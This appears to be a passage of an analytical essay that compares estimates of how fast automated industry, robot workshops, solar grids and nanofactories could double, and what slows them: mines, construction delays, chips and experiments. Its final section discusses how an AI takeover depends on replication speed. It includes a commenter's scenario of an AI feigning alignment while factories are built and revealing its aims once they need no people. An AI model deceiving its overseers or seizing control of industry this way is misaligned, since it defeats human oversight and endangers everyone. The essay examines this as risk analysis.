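Forethought's yearly doubling comes from two rough calculations. The first divides US manufacturing's $5.4 trillion of physical capital by the $2.6 trillion of value the sector added in 2022, which gives a doubling time of about two years. (The note has "billion" instead of "trillion".) Forethought then assumes that abundant AI management would make the same equipment two to four times as productive. The second calculation starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people paid $40,000 a year each, because it works day and night at the pace of the best workers. It would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens that to between one and two years, since new robots need new factories and rushed construction costs more, then halves it because AI would replace the human planning and design work included in a robot's price.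 An appendix concludes with a more cautious real-world estimate of a "few years".

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure with better data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, Binder adds the equipment each industry holds, replaces every worker with robots and computers, and calculates the fastest the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything. He finds that it could double in about a year using 2017 production methods. The price of robots has little effect on this result, since even if robot bodies and computing cost ten times his central estimate, the economy would double in a little over two years at today's rate of equipment use.

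*The AI industrial explosion, part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months using existing technology but different production methods. The changes are to remove offices and other things that exist only for human workers, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and allow old production recipes, some from as far back as 1947, that used more labour and less equipment.

Binder's fastest doubling time covers only the energy sector. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* designs a solar power system to last one year instead of 25. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, held down with steel staples. The complete system, with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, generates as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. After adding the factories that make the parts and the delays between steps, Binder finds that the shortest possible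 doubling time is 9 to 23 days, depending on the design. The robots, chips and vehicles in the same economy could take longer to double.

The engineer Carl Feynman, Richard Feynman's son, uses the scaling law directly. In *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine*, he describes a metal shed about a metre across, with a mass of 50 kilograms and full of robot arms and machine tools, with an AI in a distant data centre in control. He estimates that a human machinist would need a year to build a copy of an ordinary machine shop. His tools are one-fifth normal size and should run five times as fast. The robots work around the clock, which saves another factor of four, but he doubles the time because they are clumsier than people:

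1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 year, or about five weeks

The fivefold speedup assumes that tools keep the same speed as they shrink. At constant acceleration, copying would be only 2.2 times faster and take 12 weeks. If the tools had the same power per kilogram as full-sized ones and spent it on cutting and bending, there would be no speedup, and a copy would take six months. Shrinking by a factor of five is a modest change, though, and stronger motors could probably supply the extra power. His shed draws three kilowatts, or 60 watts per kilogram, which over five weeks comes to about 190 MJ per kilogram of machine. That is consistent with the embodied energy of ordinary industry, although it leaves out the energy for making the steel.

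The starting figure of a year is less secure. Carl Feynman checked it with one professional machinist, but a commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a forum post about replicators of all sizes, guesses five years, much of it spent on repetitive parts such as screws. That would turn the five weeks into six months. The shed also imports its electronics, steel and cutting fluid. Feynman's plan for a billion sheds in three years needs a billion sets of these imports, so outside chip factories would have to grow at the same pace.

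In a comment on part 3 of Binder's series, Carl Feynman says that shrinking the machines gave him his largest single gain, but that ovens, heat diffusion and electric motors do not shrink well. He would let the small machines multiply first and build full-sized equipment at the end. Hall's calculation leads to the same strategy for molecular arms.

Older designs fall in the same range. Freitas and Merkle list a proposal by Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt for 20-kilogram machines that would copy themselves in about four and a half months. They also estimate that 3D printers of 200 to 500 kilograms need one to three months to produce their own weight.

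| Machinery | Doubling or copying time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated industry, existing methods | about 1 year | Forethought; *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* |
| The same, with methods suited to cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months | *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* |
| Workshop with one-fifth-size tools | 5 weeks | Carl Feynman |
| Thin solar panels and grid, energy limit only | 9 to 23 days | *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* |
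| Tabletop nanofactory | 15 hours | Phoenix |
| One-kilogram nanofactory | 1 hour | Drexler |

Nanofactories would lose some of their lead once they had to power a whole economy. Binder notes that a nanotechnological system that stores electricity overnight and sends it across a country has the same storage and transmission costs as his solar grid, so the system's doubling time would still be weeks. If it could do everything locally, panel thickness would set the limit, and he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days.

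### Extrapolating from a year to days

Forethought also argues that production of ordinary robots would speed up as people, or AIs, gained experience in making them. In many industries, costs halve after a fairly regular number of doublings in cumulative production, a pattern called an experience curve. Forethought assumes that robot costs halve after every one to five doublings, and that the time to double the robot population falls in proportion to cost.

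The note then estimates how far the number of robots could grow. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Forethought wrote it. Five per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 10^14 of them at 100 watts each, which is a billion times as many. Over that range, the doubling time falls from a year to a few days in the conservative case and a few hours in the middle case. In the aggressive case it falls below a second, which is a good reason to distrust the method in that case.

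The billionfold range depends on counting only humanoid robots. A self-copying industry consists mostly of furnaces, machine tools, power stations and buildings, which people have long experience of making. Power may be a better measure of the room to grow. People now use about 20 trillion watts, and five per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth is about 10,000 trillion watts, or 500 times as much. Over a 500-fold expansion, the same curves cut a one-year doubling time to about 15 weeks in the conservative case, six and a half weeks in the middle case and 18 hours in the aggressive case. Forethought itself concedes that one kind of equipment with a slow learning rate and no substitute could hold up all the rest.

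In the comments on the note, one reader argued that a superintelligence would learn faster than these curves allow. Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that learning ten times as much from each robot would give a one-time jump along the curve and leave its slope unchanged. On the 500-fold range, this would shorten the middle case to about three weeks. Another reader asked why evolution should limit speed. Davidson agreed that he had been wrong to call the fruit-fly figure an upper bound, and now treats it as an estimate of the limit that could be too fast or too slow. He also pointed out that Forethought's figures assume full reinvestment. People now reinvest about a fifth of output, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long.

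### Mines, construction and capital

One critic of Forethought's note objected that robots cannot build factories without raw materials. A typical new mine takes over a decade of exploration and study, nearly two years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years to build. The reply was that a three-year delay does not mean a three-year doubling time, because each round of construction can open eight times as many mines as the last.

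That works if mining is a small share of the economy. When an economy doubles every D years, equipment that takes L years to start working displaces up to 2^(L/D) times as much growth as equipment that works immediately. With a one-year doubling time and a three-year wait, the factor is eight. Binder puts mining at only about 1 per cent of output, so the delay would raise that share to 8 per cent at most. He also finds that if poorer ores meant metal mining needed two or three times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 a year to about 0.77.

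At five weeks per doubling, the same three-year wait would multiply the cost about two billion times. So an AI can't combine a doubling time of weeks with mines that take years to open, unless a large stockpile or a supply of scrap covers the gap. Otherwise it has to open mines within weeks or use machinery that doesn't need them. Replicators that need only air and water have an advantage here.

Construction delays work the same way for factories. Part 3 of Binder's series uses the formula

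g = k × e^(−gL)

where g is the growth rate, k is what the growth rate would be without delay, and L is the time between committing materials and starting production. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could finish some plants in three to six months. Because builders commit materials gradually, the effective delay is about half of that.

A factory with an own-mass time of a year and a delay of three months doubles in ten months, compared with eight without the delay. If better technology cut the own-mass time to a week but left the delay unchanged, the factory would still take nearly five weeks to double. If new machines in the shrunken factory started work a day after their materials went in, an own-mass time of 17 minutes would give a doubling time of about five hours. Cutting the own-mass time to the original 30 seconds would only reduce that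 to 2.7 hours. Once machines are fast, delays from curing, testing, cooling and transport affect the doubling time more than machine speed does.

On capital, the critic argued that rapid growth would raise interest rates and make mines hard to finance. The reply was that rates would rise, but companies would build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Binder makes the same argument. A machine built to last 30 years is wasteful if the economy doubles every year, because for nearly all of its working life it is a negligible part of the total stock. An AI that owned the factories would also not need to borrow, though it would still have to choose between mines and more robots.

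The effect of chip production is harder to settle. A commenter on part 1 thought that the long lead times of advanced chip production would be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year. Binder answered that chips need only a small share of the physical capital, so a larger chip industry could make up for the lead times. He said he had not investigated this in detail.

The economists Jones and Tonetti give a more general reason for caution. They calculate that the US private sector would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth after 1950 if machines had improved as they did but taken over no new kinds of task. The tasks that machines could not do would have held back the rest. Binder replies to this kind of argument that people freed from other work could do the remaining tasks. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short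 of workers. That is a good reply for a company, but an AI trying to do without people would not have those workers.

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the economy would also need time to reach its maximum growth rate, because it now makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Part of the large starting stock in the doubling table is therefore the wrong kind, and the yearly rate applies only after several years of conversion.

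### The time before the first copy

These times don't include developing a working copier. If that takes two years, the total time to reach a billion tonnes from a picogram is about 27 months with a doubling time of a day, and just over 24 months with a doubling time of an hour.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a short development time because the work seems to them to be mostly thinking. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives their reasons. They concede that fast thought alone is not enough. If a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours of travel by horse, a car ten times faster cuts the trip only to 72 minutes. But a clever planner can also shorten the hour in the shop. Similarly, an AI could find the answer in old data, run many tests at once, invent faster tests, or build a device that works whichever guess turns out to be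 right. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early after researchers used better methods and equipment to map most of the genome in the last two years. They also cite Einstein, whose theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit years before the 1919 eclipse provided a new test.

These examples show that good thinking reduces the need for experiments, but both relied on a lot of data. The genome project still took 13 years and had to read the DNA. Einstein had centuries of astronomical records, while nobody has records of how diamond machinery wears, sticks or misplaces atoms.

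The forum post *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* accepts for the sake of argument that such machines are possible. It argues that an AI would need years of help from top laboratories to build them, and that its operators could refuse. An engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have tested every component on it, but no comparable catalogue of tested parts exists for non-biological nanomachines. The post argues that simulating large systems from basic physics takes too much computation, and that an AI could not secretly collect the missing data through unrelated experiments. According to the post, this will probably hold for at least several more years, though better robots or more automated factories could change it.

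Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out predicting how proteins fold. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence could not do this, but AlphaFold 2, which is far from superintelligent, later did it for most natural proteins. The example is a good reason to distrust confident claims of impossibility, but AlphaFold also depended on earlier experiments, since it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over five decades. Other commenters argued that approximate methods already predict the behaviour of small molecular systems well, and that a designer needs computationally intensive simulations only for the basic parts. That would help most with the stiff, regular parts in Drexler's designs, whose behaviour should be easier to calculate than a protein's.

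Recent work supports each side in part. In 2025 Bruno Correia's group in Lausanne and its collaborators published BindCraft, an automated method for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. In laboratory tests, 10 to 100 per cent of the designs worked, depending on the target, and the average was a little under half. A few years earlier, designers often had to test thousands of candidates to find one that worked. The same year as BindCraft, a team at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for a small virus that infects only bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. This is direct evidence that AI can design something that copies itself, although the team started from a natural virus, and viruses need a living cell to copy them.

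Such success rates would still leave testing to do. Suppose a device needs ten new proteins and each design works 46 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten work at the first attempt is about 1 in 2,400. If a laboratory tests seven candidates for each protein, 70 in all, the chance of finding at least one working version of each is about seven in eight. The tests can all run at once, so they might add weeks instead of years, but someone has to run them. The calculation also leaves out getting the ten proteins to work together, which is often harder than making them.

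Automated laboratories can take over some of this work. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the AI model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. Over six rounds, the model planned more than 36,000 reactions for making protein outside cells and cut the cost by about 40 per cent. Robots can make each round much larger, but a designer who needs the results of one round to plan the next still has to wait for them.

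None of this evidence concerns diamond or other dry machinery, where laboratories still struggle to keep a single tip working. It is more relevant to the route of using proteins to build harder tools, which Drexler proposed in 1981 and Yudkowsky and Soares also favour.

Few people have tried to estimate the total. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Ho (2026) complain that forecasters study how capable AI will become but rarely ask how hard particular technologies are to develop. They can think of only one public example that does this with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's solar design, and they call the fruit-fly comparison weak evidence on its own. They propose defining one technology concretely, stating what the AIs can do, and then estimating the time or resources needed.

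Even a crude estimate shows that the disagreement is over how long the machines would take to develop. The critic of "diamondoid bacteria" thought nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the present rate of research. If a quarter of that time were unavoidable waiting for experiments, an AI that thought instantly would still need 15 years. If the experiments also ran ten times faster, it would need 18 months, and if they ran a hundred times faster, about eight weeks. None of these figures depends on how fast the machines work once built.

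### How much a takeover depends on microscale speed

Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story doesn't involve atomic manufacturing, so the supplement to If Anyone Builds It describes their guess about nanotechnology as not "critical" to the book. They think a superintelligence would probably have an overwhelming advantage but could win with a smaller one.

Copying speed matters much more for their claim that a lead of only months could let the first AI destroy all its competitors. Binder observes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A three-month lead would then mean less than 20 per cent more production. The same lead would mean about six times the production with Carl Feynman's doubling time of five weeks, and about 8,000 times with a doubling time of one week.

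Those ratios apply only if both sides start with an industry of the same size. An AI that starts with a one-picogram seed and doubles it every week has about eight billionths of a gram after three months. To reach a billion tonnes in that time, it would have to double the mass every day and have enough energy to sustain that growth. So the strongest version of the claim holds only if the doubling time is near the fast end of the corrected range or the seed is already large.

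Slower routes need more cooperation from people, or at least their inaction. An AI could gain power through human institutions without new machinery, but it would depend on the people who run its power stations and make its chips. The forum post on nanobots argues that an AI that killed everyone before replacing them would have no good way to keep expanding. As long as that is true, the AI has a reason to behave well, whatever its final goals, and its operators have time to study it.

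*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that factories of ordinary robots would be enough to replace human industry. They would need the whole supply chain, from mines to chip plants, and control over enough of it that nobody could shut it down. One commenter expects an AI on this route to appear perfectly aligned, help investors and governments build the factories, and show its real aims only when the factories could run without people. The commenter also thinks that if an AI is only slightly superhuman and has no better tools than robot factories, people might get two or three attempts at alignment instead of one, though they would have to coordinate to use them.

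Some commenters on Forethought's note suggest a middle route, in which an AI designs organisms that breed as fast as fruit flies and then combine into larger working bodies. This would avoid diamond chemistry and much of the global supply chain. Davidson doubted that any known organism breeds and combines this way, and asked how such creatures would take instructions. Designing them would also require far more knowledge of biology than designing single proteins, so most of the takeover time would pass before the first doubling, as with the nanofactory.
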